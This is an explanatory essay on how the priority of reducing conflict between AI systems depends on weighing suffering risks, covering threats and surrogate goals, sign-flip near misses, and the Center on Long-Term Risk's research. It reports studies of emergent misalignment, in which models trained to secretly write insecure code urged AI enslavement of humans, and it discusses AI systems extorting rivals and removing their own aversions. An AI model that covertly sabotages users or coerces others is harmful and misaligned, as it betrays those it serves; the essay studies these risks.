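# Reducing conflict between AI systems: how its priority depends on how much worst-case outcomes count

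## What AI conflict, executed threats and suffering risks are

AI conflict means damaging clashes between powerful AI systems, or between people who act through such systems. It includes wars and threats carried out because the target did not give in. Most of the people who study it want to improve the long-term future and expect AI to determine much of how that future goes. Some of them put AI conflict near the top of their priorities, while others rank it below getting AI systems to do what people intend.

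The Center on Long-Term Risk is a UK charity that researches how to reduce risks of astronomical suffering from advanced AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research in cooperative AI, which aims to help AI systems and their users reach outcomes that are better for all parties. The foundation began with a $15 million commitment from the funder Macroscopic Ventures.

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the course of civilisation, as the industrial revolution did. Conflict is possible whether it is a single system that pursues its own plans or a large collection of narrower tools that people use. Many writers on the subject instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system that can do roughly the full range of tasks that people can.

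Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority and that we can do something about it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* treats these as separate claims, and the second is less certain. The moral claim depends largely on how many beings could exist in the future. If civilisation spreads through space, or if digital minds become possible, they could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. The practical claim faces a problem that philosophers call cluelessness. The effects of an action centuries from now may be too hard to predict, and small improvements may fade or even reverse. Longtermists usually reply by pointing to persistent states, which the world would not leave for a very long time after entering them. If one such state is more prone to disaster than another, and if people can affect which of them the world enters, then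 longtermists need to forecast only the period before the world enters one. They still have to work out which state is the dangerous one, and the guide acknowledges that this may be very hard. An AI system that could defeat its rivals and protect its own goals from change might create a persistent state, which is a large part of why longtermists focus so much on AI.

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. Such a system can still misunderstand its overseers or make mistakes, and it can serve overseers who want a war. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* concentrates on "unendorsed" conflict, which results from a series of decisions that none of the humans behind the systems would approve after proper reflection. Whether alignment would prevent such conflict is one of the main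 points in dispute.

### Three ways in which conflict does harm

The conflicts that matter here are costly ones, which Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines as those where another outcome was possible that everyone involved would have preferred. A disagreement, or a contest that somebody loses, need not meet this definition. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 10 units to each. Country A would win a war with 60 per cent probability, and each side would lose 3 units by fighting. War is then worth an average of 6 − 3 = 3 units to country A and 4 − 3 = 1 to country B. Both would do better by drawing lots for the territory at the same odds, which would be worth an average of 6 to A and 4 to B. Real states fight wars anyway, and very capable AI systems might too, for reasons involving secrecy, trust and clashing commitments.

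Spite is the exception, because if an agent values its opponent's losses, there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to war. Clifton thinks pure spite is unlikely, but milder spite makes every other cause of conflict worse. To cover such cases, the Center on Long-Term Risk counts a conflict as costly if it is costly by human standards, regardless of how the AI systems value it. This report uses "AI conflict" in that sense from here on.

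The harm takes three forms, and much of the later argument depends on keeping them apart.

Wars destroy resources such as matter, energy and machinery, or divert them into weapons. The loss is only as large as the good those resources would otherwise have done.

A war can also kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of any say in its future. In either case, what is lost is everything the future might have held. One scenario in the literature is a "flash war" between AI systems while several of them are becoming powerful at once.

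In some conflicts, one side deliberately brings about what the other most wants to avoid, precisely because the other wants to avoid it. This differs in kind from other harms of conflict. If an empty universe has zero value, destruction can at most reduce the value of a good future to zero, while deliberate harm can make it negative. The field therefore considers outcomes worse than extinction, and people who care mainly about losing good futures can worry about different parts of the same war than people who care mainly about suffering.

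### Threats and trades

Most deliberate harm in these scenarios comes from threats. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether groups with different values could bargain their way to a very good future, gives an example. Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all, so she can threaten to mistreat lots of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless.

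Suppose Bob's resources would do 100 units of good by his own reckoning. Alice demands 30 of them and threatens mistreatment that Bob considers as bad as losing 50. If he gives in, he is left with 70. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, he is left with the equivalent of 50. Either way, he is worse off than if Alice had never existed. A trade cannot do this to him, because he can decline it. If he pays a bird-seller to free a caged bird, he does so because he prefers that to keeping his money.

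A threat can look much like a trade. Suppose Alice already runs a farm where animals live badly, because it makes money, and Bob pays her to treat them better. Much as in the earlier case, Alice gets money and animals suffer less, but this is a trade because she would have run the farm even if Bob didn't exist. The earlier case is a threat because Alice would have left the animals alone if nobody had cared about them.

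An executed threat is a threatened harm that somebody carries out because the target did not give in. Both sides lose, since Bob sees the animals suffer and Alice has gone to the trouble of hurting them for no gain. Alice might still carry out the threat because she committed to it in advance, which is the surest way to make Bob believe it, and the threat can only influence him if he does. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns about this risk in its own field, because the abilities that let an agent commit to a fair agreement would also let it commit to a coercive threat. A threat that works spares the animals but still does harm, because Bob gives up resources to Alice.

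Alice need not be cruel. She is indifferent to suffering and threatens it only because Bob cares about it; if he had cared about waterfalls, she would have threatened those. This helps answer a question raised by a reviewer of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda in the *Alignment Newsletter*, who asked why an amoral AI system would cause human suffering when it would have no obvious use for it, as opposed to human absence. The reviewer answered that conflict and carried-out threats are the most plausible route. The Center agrees, and suspects that threats against altruistic values in particular may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It cites the Cold War as a precedent for the danger of strategic threats in general.

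One kind of remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. A proposal of this kind, the surrogate goal, would have Bob hand his negotiations to an AI system that takes threats to do something harmless (simulating clouds, in Clifton's example) exactly as seriously as threats against animals. Alice can then threaten to simulate clouds and expect the same concessions as before. If bargaining breaks down and she carries out her threat, she simulates clouds instead of harming animals.

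### What counts as an s-risk

Executed threats on a large enough scale would be one kind of suffering risk, or s-risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the sum, over all the ways the future might go, of the suffering in each multiplied by its probability. It excludes suffering that nobody descended from Earth's civilisation could ever affect.

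Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the future contains 1 unit of suffering and a 1 per cent chance that it contains 1,000. Expected suffering is then about 11 units, 10 of which come from the unlikely case. By this measure, an event that would add 100 units is an s-risk, while one that would add a hundredth of a unit isn't. The definition doesn't set an exact threshold between the two, and the threshold depends on how much suffering one expects, so two people with different forecasts can disagree about whether the same event qualifies.

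An earlier definition counted an event as an s-risk if it would cause vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda noticed that this would seem to include a fairly cheerful science-fiction future in which people have settled a great many planets that each resemble Earth today. Under the current wording, whether that future counts depends on how much suffering one expected to begin with. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) instead requires suffering several orders of magnitude beyond today's, which excludes factory farming, even though farms now kill some 70 billion land animals a year. On any of these definitions, an s-risk can occur in a mostly happy future, because it is enough for one per cent of an astronomically large population to suffer terribly.

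Baumann sorts s-risks by how they come about. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of pursuing a goal causes great suffering as a side effect. Factory farming works this way on a smaller scale, and so, for the most part, did slavery. Future versions might involve digital minds forced to do computational work, or detailed simulations that a civilisation runs for research or entertainment and that happen to contain sentient beings. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. The standard example is wild animals on many planets suffering from hunger, disease and predation, though this suffering would count as incidental if people had spread the wildlife there. Baumann finds natural s-risks the least worrying, since astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere.

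In agential s-risks, an agent causes harm intentionally. The motive may be sadism, hatred of outsiders or a wish to make wrongdoers suffer. Another case is the "near miss", in which developers try to give an AI system humane values but make a small error, and the system ends up seeking suffering instead of preventing it. Baumann and the Center on Long-Term Risk also class conflict as agential, though the fit is a little awkward. Alice harms the animals intentionally but doesn't want their suffering for its own sake. The misery of soldiers and bystanders in an ordinary war looks more like a side effect, which a strict reading of the typology could class as incidental. Baumann classes war as agential because extreme conflict feeds sadism, tribalism and vengefulness, and may push the parties to threaten the worst outcomes they can think of.

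### The moral views involved

Classical utilitarians hold that the best outcome has the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, with equal amounts counting equally. People with suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing suffering, especially intense suffering, than to creating good things. Some of them hold that only a much greater amount of good could make up for a given amount of suffering. Others give the worst suffering absolute priority, so that no amount of happiness could make up for it.

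Suppose that in some future, 99 people live wonderful lives for every one who lives in misery, and each life counts as one unit, good or bad. A classical utilitarian scores this future at 99 − 1 = 98 and considers it very good. Someone who gives suffering 200 times the weight scores it at 99 − 200 = −101 and would prefer that it not exist. Someone who gives such misery absolute priority would not consider the 99 good lives until the one person was safe from misery.

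A view is downside-focused if following it in practice means making bad outcomes less likely, whether those involve suffering, inequality, violated rights or something else. Whether a view is downside-focused therefore depends partly on facts about the world. For example, a classical utilitarian who became convinced that terrible futures are likely and easy to prevent, and that wonderful ones are out of reach, would have downside-focused priorities without having changed any moral opinion.

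The harm weight, *w*, also depends on both facts and values. It is the number of units of resources that must be spent on the best goods to offset one unit spent on the worst harms. If *w* = 10, spending one per cent of the future's resources on executed threats cancels out ten per cent spent as well as possible. Suffering-focused people will tend to have a high *w*. But a classical utilitarian might too, if a given quantity of matter and energy can produce more intense suffering than happiness, a possibility that Forethought raises.

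### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that AI conflict is possible or thinks it would be fine. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects disagreement to be mostly about quantities: how likely and how large the various conflicts are, how aligned AI systems must be before anyone can influence their behaviour in a conflict, and how well particular measures work compared with alignment research. People also disagree about moral weights. Knutsson (2025) adds in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* that measures against one risk may increase another, so nobody can rank the risks one at a time.

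How highly a person ranks conflict prevention thus depends on their moral weights, on probabilities, and on how much the work can change, and these factors can favor different rankings. Someone with a very high *w* may still put alignment first because they think aligned systems would settle their disputes peacefully and little else would help. A classical utilitarian may put conflict first because they think wars could destroy a large share of what aligned systems would otherwise build.

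## Why suffering-focused longtermists put AI conflict near the top

The suffering-focused case for preventing AI conflict has four premises. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the first three in its beginner's guide to argue for reducing s-risks of every kind. Clifton added the fourth in the preface to the center's 2019–2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

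1. The long-term future matters greatly, and people today can change it for the better.
2. Preventing intense suffering is among the most important moral duties.
3. Most of the suffering that anyone could prevent lies in the worst outcomes.
4. Threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of that suffering.

People disagree with different parts of the argument. Classical utilitarians often deny that suffering has this priority, and some suffering-focused people would rather work on cruel rulers or digital minds than on conflict.

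### What supports the premises

The argument about the long-term future depends on two claims, that some futures contain astronomically more suffering than others and that present choices affect which one comes about. Besides aiming for a safer state that lasts, people today could try to leave later generations better placed to act, since those generations will know more about the dangers they face. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering. Helping later generations still takes some foresight, because the knowledge and power that would help them prevent suffering could also help them cause it.

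Preventing intense suffering can be a top duty without being the only one. Some people hold the Asymmetry, the view that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a happy life is at best neutral. They may care a lot about making existing people happier, but they don't think anyone has failed if a happy planet never comes to exist. A more common view also gives suffering extra weight. Many people think that each extra miserable life is equally bad however many there are already, but that extra happy lives matter less and less as their number grows. If a fixed share of lives are miserable, the misery then outweighs the happiness once the population is large enough. Suppose that *n* happy lives are worth √*n*, that each miserable life counts as −1, and that one life in a hundred is miserable. A population of 100 scores √99 − 1, or about 9. A population of a million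 scores √990,000 − 10,000, or about −9,000.

The rest of the argument works only if reducing suffering gets fairly strong priority. The beginner's guide builds on Gloor's 2018 essay on downside-focused priorities. Gloor thinks a view clearly gives suffering enough priority if it treats reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times more important than creating the best possible happiness, and finds the priorities less clear at lower ratios.

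Someone with no special moral view about suffering could also prioritise reducing s-risks on practical grounds. Few people work on s-risks, so good opportunities may remain. Preventing vast suffering may also be easier than securing a wonderful future, since it might only require blocking a single cause rather than getting many things right at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that reducing s-risks from AI may take only coarse steering of a system's preferences, while making misalignment very unlikely may require a different way of building AI. But s-risks may be less neglected than they seem, because people working on other problems, such as political polarisation, may be reducing s-risks without having heard of them.

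Gloor argues for concentrating on the worst outcomes by comparing two futures. In one, life on Earth goes on indefinitely much as it is now, factory farms included. In the other, a civilisation spreads through space and fills it with minds that suffer. Suppose each future has a 10 per cent chance, and the earthbound one contains one unit of suffering while the spacefaring one contains a million. Turning the earthbound future into a paradise would prevent an average of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units. Cutting the chance of the spacefaring future by one percentage point would prevent an average of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units.

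With these numbers, cutting the chance of disaster by one in ten million would do as much good as creating the paradise. The argument can therefore hold even if the likelihood of disaster is very uncertain, but doubt about whether anyone knows how to reduce that likelihood weakens it more.

Familiar kinds of suffering may also need less help from people alive today. Health and life satisfaction have improved over time, and cultivated meat may end the demand for farmed animals, so later generations may be willing and able to deal with poverty and disease. As far as anyone knows, suffering exists on only one small planet, so there is far more room for things to get worse than to get better.

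Sceptics can object that nothing on this scale has ever happened and that few agents want suffering for its own sake. Gloor replies that there are many possible routes to such a disaster, even if each is unlikely, and that the severity of suffering risks (s-risks) may follow a power law, as the death tolls of wars may. Under a power law, a few extreme events account for most of the harm, so a long period without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. Suffering-focused longtermists have no settled estimate of the risk. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) considers s-risks comparable to extinction in severity and probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's more recent guide describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than extinction.

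Suffering-focused longtermists prioritize AI conflict because it can lead to deliberate harm, which can be worse than harm caused as a side effect. An AI system that causes suffering as a side effect has no reason to cause more than its purpose requires, but one that wants to coerce a compassionate opponent does, because a worse threat gives it more leverage.

This difference came up in a discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface. The *Alignment Newsletter* reviewer had doubted that an amoral AI would have any use for suffering. A reader objected that an intergalactic civilisation that spent 0.01 per cent of its resources on nature simulations or extremely realistic video games could cause far more suffering than Earth has ever seen. The reviewer agreed and narrowed the claim to the biggest s-risks, in which there is "widespread optimization for suffering".

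Side effects might harm more beings than threats would, but less intensely, and nobody knows which would cause more harm overall. Clifton, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, judges that several of the largest s-risks in expectation involve deliberate harm, but offers no calculation. The premise about threats has the least support of the four.

Clifton's practical case is somewhat stronger. Preventing catastrophic conflict ought to be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else people want from AI. Clifton acknowledges that solving the more general problems of alignment and cooperation might be the best way to prevent conflict, and that influencing a system after alignment has failed might be harder than preventing the failure. But very few people outside the Center had tried this approach, so even modest research could show whether it works. Clifton thinks many longtermists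 have reason to support the work, but calls it "more clearly important" on downside-focused views.

### Why misalignment ranks lower

In the standard picture of an AI catastrophe, a system pursues some pointless goal, such as making paperclips, and kills everyone in the process. Most longtermists consider this close to the worst possible outcome. Suffering-focused longtermists also think it would be terrible, but they rank catastrophes mainly by how much suffering follows, and paperclips don't suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an early statement of this view, argues more generally that futures in which humans die out could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain.

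Even a system that is indifferent to suffering can find suffering useful in a conflict, as Alice did. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 *Model Persona Research Agenda* ranks AI failures. If AI systems end up misaligned, the Center would prefer them to be indifferent rather than malicious, to be cooperative rather than uncooperative, and to stay on Earth rather than settle space.

However, Gloor expects that a superintelligent system indifferent to suffering would create suffering minds for even a slight benefit to its goals. It might need vast numbers of robot overseers and scientists, or detailed simulations of evolution, and some of these might be sentient. Whether digital minds can suffer is controversial, but Gloor thinks even a 5 per cent chance would matter a lot at this scale. On this account, misaligned AI is a serious s-risk in its own right. It ranks below conflict only if the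 suffering it causes by accident is much less intense than what a threatener would cause on purpose, or if other people are already doing enough about it.

Preventing other causes of extinction, such as pandemics and nuclear war, looks unpromising to a strongly suffering-focused person, and might even look harmful, because without humans there would probably be no settlement of space from Earth and so none of the s-risks it could bring. But Gloor estimates an 80 to 93 per cent chance that a pandemic or nuclear war of this kind would only delay the settlement of space, and adds that the civilisation that rebuilt might well have worse values or politics than the present one. Gloor also argues that suffering-focused people should not make extinction more likely, partly because morality includes respect for other people's life goals. Gloor recognises that many people will still see the view's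 implications for extinction as a reason to reject it.

### How alignment could backfire

Suffering-focused people have some reason to support alignment research, since aligned systems would presumably share the common human dislike of suffering. A system that cared about suffering would give up some efficiency to avoid it, for instance by running fewer or less detailed simulations. Aligned systems might also be less willing than unaligned ones to start destructive conflicts.

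But an obedient system would be very useful to a cruel ruler. A system with ordinary human values might spread life through space, because people tend to value life, and then do little for the creatures that suffer. Developers might also lock in a definition of suffering that leaves out, say, digital minds resembling insects. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, stress cases like these, in which the technical work succeeds but the values are the problem. They warn that aligning powerful AI with current values could make society's moral blind spots permanent.

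Alignment also affects who can threaten whom. Nobody can extort a paperclip maximiser by threatening animals, because it doesn't care about them. But if one powerful system cares about what humans care about and its rival doesn't, the rival could try to extort it by threatening those things. Gloor lists this scenario as one way the future could turn out badly even if almost everything goes right.

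A more direct danger is the near miss, in which a small error in giving an AI system humane values leads to disaster. Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, describes two versions. In "SignFlip", a system contains a perfect description of what humanity values, but a stray error puts a minus sign in front of it, so the system optimizes for the worst possible universe. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask a system to fill space with happy creatures, but its concept of happiness is slightly wrong, and it creates enormous numbers of minds with severe mental illness. Tomasik expects the suffering in the second case to be far less dense, because the system isn't optimizing for suffering.

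Small errors in instructions can have large effects among people too. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, an aide to Hillary Clinton checked a suspicious email sent to the campaign chairman, John Podesta. The aide meant to call it illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account. This small error did more damage than an unintelligible reply would have done.

A sign flip, which reverses a system's goal, is a greater risk for people who mainly want less of something than for people who want more of something. Suppose that by default the future will contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. A system that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while a system with the sign flipped would create all the suffering that is possible. If the chance of a flip is greater than one in a million, teaching the system to oppose suffering does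 more harm than good on average. Someone who wants to create happiness has much less to fear from a flip of that value alone. A system that minimised happiness would have little to destroy, because the universe contains little happiness compared with what is possible.

Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled view of whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and the literal version of the error should be easy to guard against, since memory chips can correct errors and separate teams can check each other's work. The Center on Long-Term Risk, however, cites a 2019 case at OpenAI in which a bug trained a language model to produce the responses people rated worst instead of avoiding them. The case shows that a sign error can get into a real training run, but it is little evidence of how often one would survive in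 a system powerful enough to cause an s-risk.

The risk of a near miss is highest at some intermediate amount of alignment research. With no research, AI systems would be so far from human values that a near miss would be almost impossible, and with perfect research there would be no miss at all. Whether more research increases or reduces the risk therefore depends on which side of the peak the world is on. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, which relates tax rates to tax revenue. He thinks people concerned about near misses could do more good by studying how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research. He also doubts that near misses are always worse than complete failures. The system in MisconfiguredMinds might at least understand people well enough to avoid creating the worst agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would create it if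 doing so were useful.

People outside the suffering-focused camp also worry about near misses. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky proposes that developers keep their designs far from any system whose outcome would be worse than killing everyone quickly. An AI that contains a complete account of human values is a bad design by this standard, because the same account could be used to work out what humans would hate most. One apparent fix is to make the AI care even more about preventing something harmless, such as a meaningless code appearing on a piece of paper. If its values flipped, it would fill the universe with slips of paper bearing the code, and anyone trying to extort it would threaten to print some.

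This resembles the surrogate goals that the Center on Long-Term Risk studies, but Yudkowsky expects it to fail because the AI would realise that anyone's only reason to print the code was its own aversion, and would remove that aversion from its successors. He would instead build early systems for limited tasks, without trying to teach them all of human values. Training examples could also give death and fates worse than death the same label, so that the AI would not learn to tell them apart.

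Suffering-focused writers disagree somewhat about the overall value of alignment research. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, it is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks. Gloor expects it to be neutral or slightly positive if researchers ignore the worst failures, but strongly positive if they work to avoid them. In practice, avoiding them means favouring systems that people can still correct after deployment, and perhaps starting with a limited system that keeps the peace and gives people more time. Many alignment researchers favour these approaches for their own reasons.

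### Rival priorities among people who focus on suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation, is less committed to focusing on AI. In its *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?*, the case for doing so is that AI could soon let harmful values dominate the future, whether through people who use it to entrench their power or through systems that escape human control. The paper lists conflict as one of several routes to vast suffering, along with misalignment, an expansion of factory farming and artificial minds that can suffer. AI systems are becoming more general and can complete longer tasks, so the chance to influence them may not last.

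One objection to prioritizing AI is that progress might stall, or that AI might spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did. This objection has weakened as AI has advanced. The more lasting objections concern how much a small group of altruists could achieve. Strong commercial and strategic pressures drive AI development, and many other people already work on it. The suffering-focused camp also disagrees about which measures would help, and even a pause in development raises difficult questions.

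The Center for Reducing Suffering takes a middle position, treating AI as important but not as the only priority. It favours building a field of suffering-focused AI governance and supporting neglected research, including on cooperative AI. So it would fund some work on AI conflict but not make it the top priority.

There are other candidates for top priority, and Clifton's preface describes several of them as important work outside the scope of the Center on Long-Term Risk's conflict agenda.

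**Malevolent rulers.** Sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, so people who enjoy cruelty may also be unusually manipulative and eager for power. With advanced AI, such a person might rule indefinitely. Even a ruler who wasn't sadistic might inflict enormous punishments, since many people feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires. There is much more historical evidence for this danger than for wars between AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks malevolent rule may also be easier to prevent than AI conflict, because people are easier to model than future AI.

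**Exploited digital minds.** How much suffering would come from using digital minds for computational work depends largely on how hard it is to build useful minds that don't suffer, which nobody knows yet. If it is easy, most of the problem goes away by itself, but if it is difficult, the minds' owners may not bother. Scientific simulations would be harder to fix, because removing the suffering from a simulated history could make it less accurate.

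The incentive to spread wildlife to other planets may be weak, but people who value undisturbed nature for its own sake would not accept digital minds as a substitute.

AI conflict differs from these other risks because threats can give an agent a reason to make suffering as bad as possible. Sadists have such a reason too, but anyone who wants to win a dispute might make a threat, even without being sadistic. There are better historical precedents for harm by malevolent rulers, and digital minds could suffer without anyone being hostile to them. A suffering-focused person could reasonably put either above conflict, depending mostly on how intense they expect the suffering to be and how much they trust arguments without historical precedent.

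The alternatives also carry risks. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings should protect digital minds and wild animals, but it might lead a future civilisation to create more of them, some with miserable lives. It could also make a near miss worse, because the AI would have been learning to care about more beings when something went wrong.

### The priority in practice, 2025–2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk's small fundraising target and hiring plans give some idea of how neglected this area is. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center was trying in December to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget and keep a year of reserves. It planned to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator. The Center had a difficult 2025. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January. Tristan Cook became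 managing director and Mia Taylor research director, but Taylor left in August and Niels Warncke took over the empirical research. The Center also cut back its community building after several departures.

The review still described the Center's research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems. In practice, the Center had two agendas. One promotes safe Pareto improvements in how AI systems bargain. The other studies "personas" in language models, meaning groups of character traits that tend to occur together. A model that picks up one trait in training may start to show others from the same group.

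The best-known result in this area is emergent misalignment, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its outputs on its *Research* page. Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then said that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. Some models gave such responses in as many as half of the test cases. The effect disappeared when the training examples showed users asking for insecure code for a computer security class. The models seem to have learned something about what sort of character would secretly sabotage a user's code.

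Later experiments produced similar effects from much more innocent training data. Training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music and architecture led it to give misaligned answers to the original study's questions 15.9 per cent of the time. Researchers at the Center have also helped develop a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction during training that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it afterwards. In a simple test, they trained a model on replies written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model went back to English but kept the capitals.

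Emergent misalignment worries suffering-focused people because the models became malicious, whereas a paperclip maximiser is indifferent. But the models expressed their malice in test conversations and had no power to act on it. The experiments show that training can produce unpleasant characters by accident, but not that a powerful system would keep such a character or then cause large-scale suffering.

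By focusing on personas, the Center is also moving away from conflict. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* set out its earlier plan, which focused on suffering that AI systems would create deliberately during conflicts. It proposed to measure traits that would make a system more likely to start or escalate a fight, including spite, vengefulness, punitiveness, a tendency to make large threats, and a willingness to take risks, since fighting is a gamble. It cautioned that researchers must distinguish punitiveness from the useful habit of enforcing norms.

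The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 persona agenda still covers spite and punitiveness but gives more weight to sadism, and it now includes motives for creating suffering outside conflict. Spite matters partly because it makes settlements harder to reach, whereas a sadistic system would be dangerous even after defeating all its rivals. The Center thinks no single path to catastrophe stands out as likely, so it changed the agenda to favor research that will be useful in many scenarios. Its *A Case for Model Persona Research* suggests that preventing malicious personas probably reduces the risk of extinction as well as s-risks.

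Some of the persona work still bears directly on conflict. In 2025 the Center studied whether models become spiteful when they train on constant-sum games, in which one player can gain only what another loses. The Cooperative AI Foundation partly funded the study. If such training does produce spite, developers who pit AI systems against each other could unintentionally make later conflicts more likely.

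By mid-2026 the balance had shifted further. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announced that the empirical team would concentrate on malevolent personas. Of the Center's eight summer research fellows, six were working on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader strategy. The Center still considers safe Pareto improvements one of the most robust ways to prevent catastrophic AI conflict. It published a new agenda on them in April and began testing whether current models would make commitments that rule them out, but reported that a staff shortage was holding the work back. It planned to run a four-week online course in August, partly to find people to hire.

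## Why other longtermists put alignment first

Most longtermists don't hold strongly suffering-focused views. They think a future full of flourishing lives would be enormously valuable, and many think the most likely way to lose it is by building powerful AI systems that nobody can control. If an AI took over and had no use for people, nearly everything good that the future might have held would be lost, even if the AI didn't hate anyone.

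Comparing work on alignment with work on conflict means considering how likely each disaster is and how much anyone can do about it, as well as how bad it would be. Suppose a good future is worth 100 units, a future run by an indifferent AI 0, and a future of vast deliberate suffering −100. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control to an indifferent AI and a 0.1 per cent chance of the deliberate suffering, and that a given amount of work would remove a tenth of either risk. Work on alignment then gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit on average, while work to prevent deliberate suffering gains 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02 units.

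The two would be equal only if the suffering were 99 times as bad as the good future is good. If the same work could remove half of the risk of deliberate suffering instead of a tenth, the suffering would need to be only 19 times as bad. These figures are invented, but they show how someone can put alignment first while agreeing that some futures are far worse than extinction.

### Whether the future would be good

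This reasoning assumes that the future will be good if people stay in control of it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried to check that assumption in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018).

They began by imagining today's world spread across space. In their model, the total welfare of people, farmed animals and wild animals was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons. It was negative when they used the square root of that number, which makes small animals count for much more. A creature with a millionth as many neurons as a person then counts for a thousandth as much instead of a millionth, and there are at least a hundred million insects and spiders for every human.

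Their second argument is that powerful agents in the future are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what people today would want after careful reflection. Descendants with more knowledge and time to think would probably move towards values that people today would endorse on reflection. If values drift at random instead, or an AI with arbitrary goals takes over, the new values will probably have little to do with human ones. Only a tiny share of possible goals are the exact reverse of what humans want.

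Indifferent agents can still cause great suffering as a side effect. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz think happiness and suffering created deliberately could matter more, because a mind designed to be as happy or as miserable as possible would produce far more happiness or misery per unit of resources than a mind designed to do a job. If many more agents want to create happiness than suffering, happiness should tend to outweigh suffering. They conclude that settling space looks good in expectation on a majority of welfare-based moral views, though not an overwhelming one, and bad only on views that focus fairly strongly on preventing harm.

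They also expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI. If so, alignment would prevent some of the worst futures as well as save the best ones. A misaligned AI would probably settle space itself, so a pessimist can't count on it to leave the universe empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put together the moral view they thought least favourable to preventing extinction. Even on that view, preventing misaligned AI from causing extinction seemed probably good, whereas targeted work against extinction in general seemed neutral or unexciting.

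For a pessimist, the value of preventing human extinction depends on who would replace humanity. Suppose that human settlement of space would do *H* units of net harm, that some other agent would settle space with probability *p* if humans died out, and that this agent would do *x* times as much harm. Keeping humans alive is then better on average only if *pxH* is greater than *H*, so *x* must be greater than 1/*p*. If a pandemic killed everyone and the chance of a successor were 10 per cent, the successor would have to be more than ten times worse than humans. With an AI takeover, *p* is close to 1, so the AI would only have to be slightly worse. One critic very tentatively finds it plausible that a misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, another reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, also argues that the value of preventing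 extinction depends on how humanity would die out.

Alignment also appeals to people who aren't longtermists. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, thinks AI and biological risks would plausibly still be its top priorities if it gave no weight to future generations or animals. This is because those risks threaten people alive today, provided that transformative AI might arrive as soon as 2030. The case for prioritising s-risks depends much more on the far future.

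### Shah's opinion of the conflict agenda

Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who doubted that an amoral AI would have any use for human suffering, reviewed the Center on Long-Term Risk's conflict agenda for the Alignment Newsletter in early 2020. He thought it made sense to focus on the agenda under a suffering-focused ethics in which s-risks "far overwhelm" extinction risks. For people who think s-risks are worse than extinction but do not completely dwarf it, he expected other technical safety research to do more good. He thought an AI that doesn't care about people was a more likely failure, and that technical work could do more about it.

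Shah gave no figures, but his reasons concern the probability of each disaster and the share of it that work can remove, two of the quantities in the example above. His conclusion therefore doesn't require classical utilitarianism, and someone who gives suffering ten times the usual weight could accept it.

Shah first posted the opinion as a comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface, where readers challenged it. One pointed out that many alignment proposals keep a human in the loop. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. It then matters under what conditions people will believe an AI's commitments, which the conflict agenda studies. Some of the agenda's research could therefore also help against an indifferent AI.

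Shah still wouldn't recommend working on those parts, which seemed to him "decidedly less impactful than other options". But he agreed that he had made the agenda sound useless for anything except s-risks and rewrote the paragraph. The final version limits the comparison to technical research and adds that the agenda could be quite important for research on strategy.

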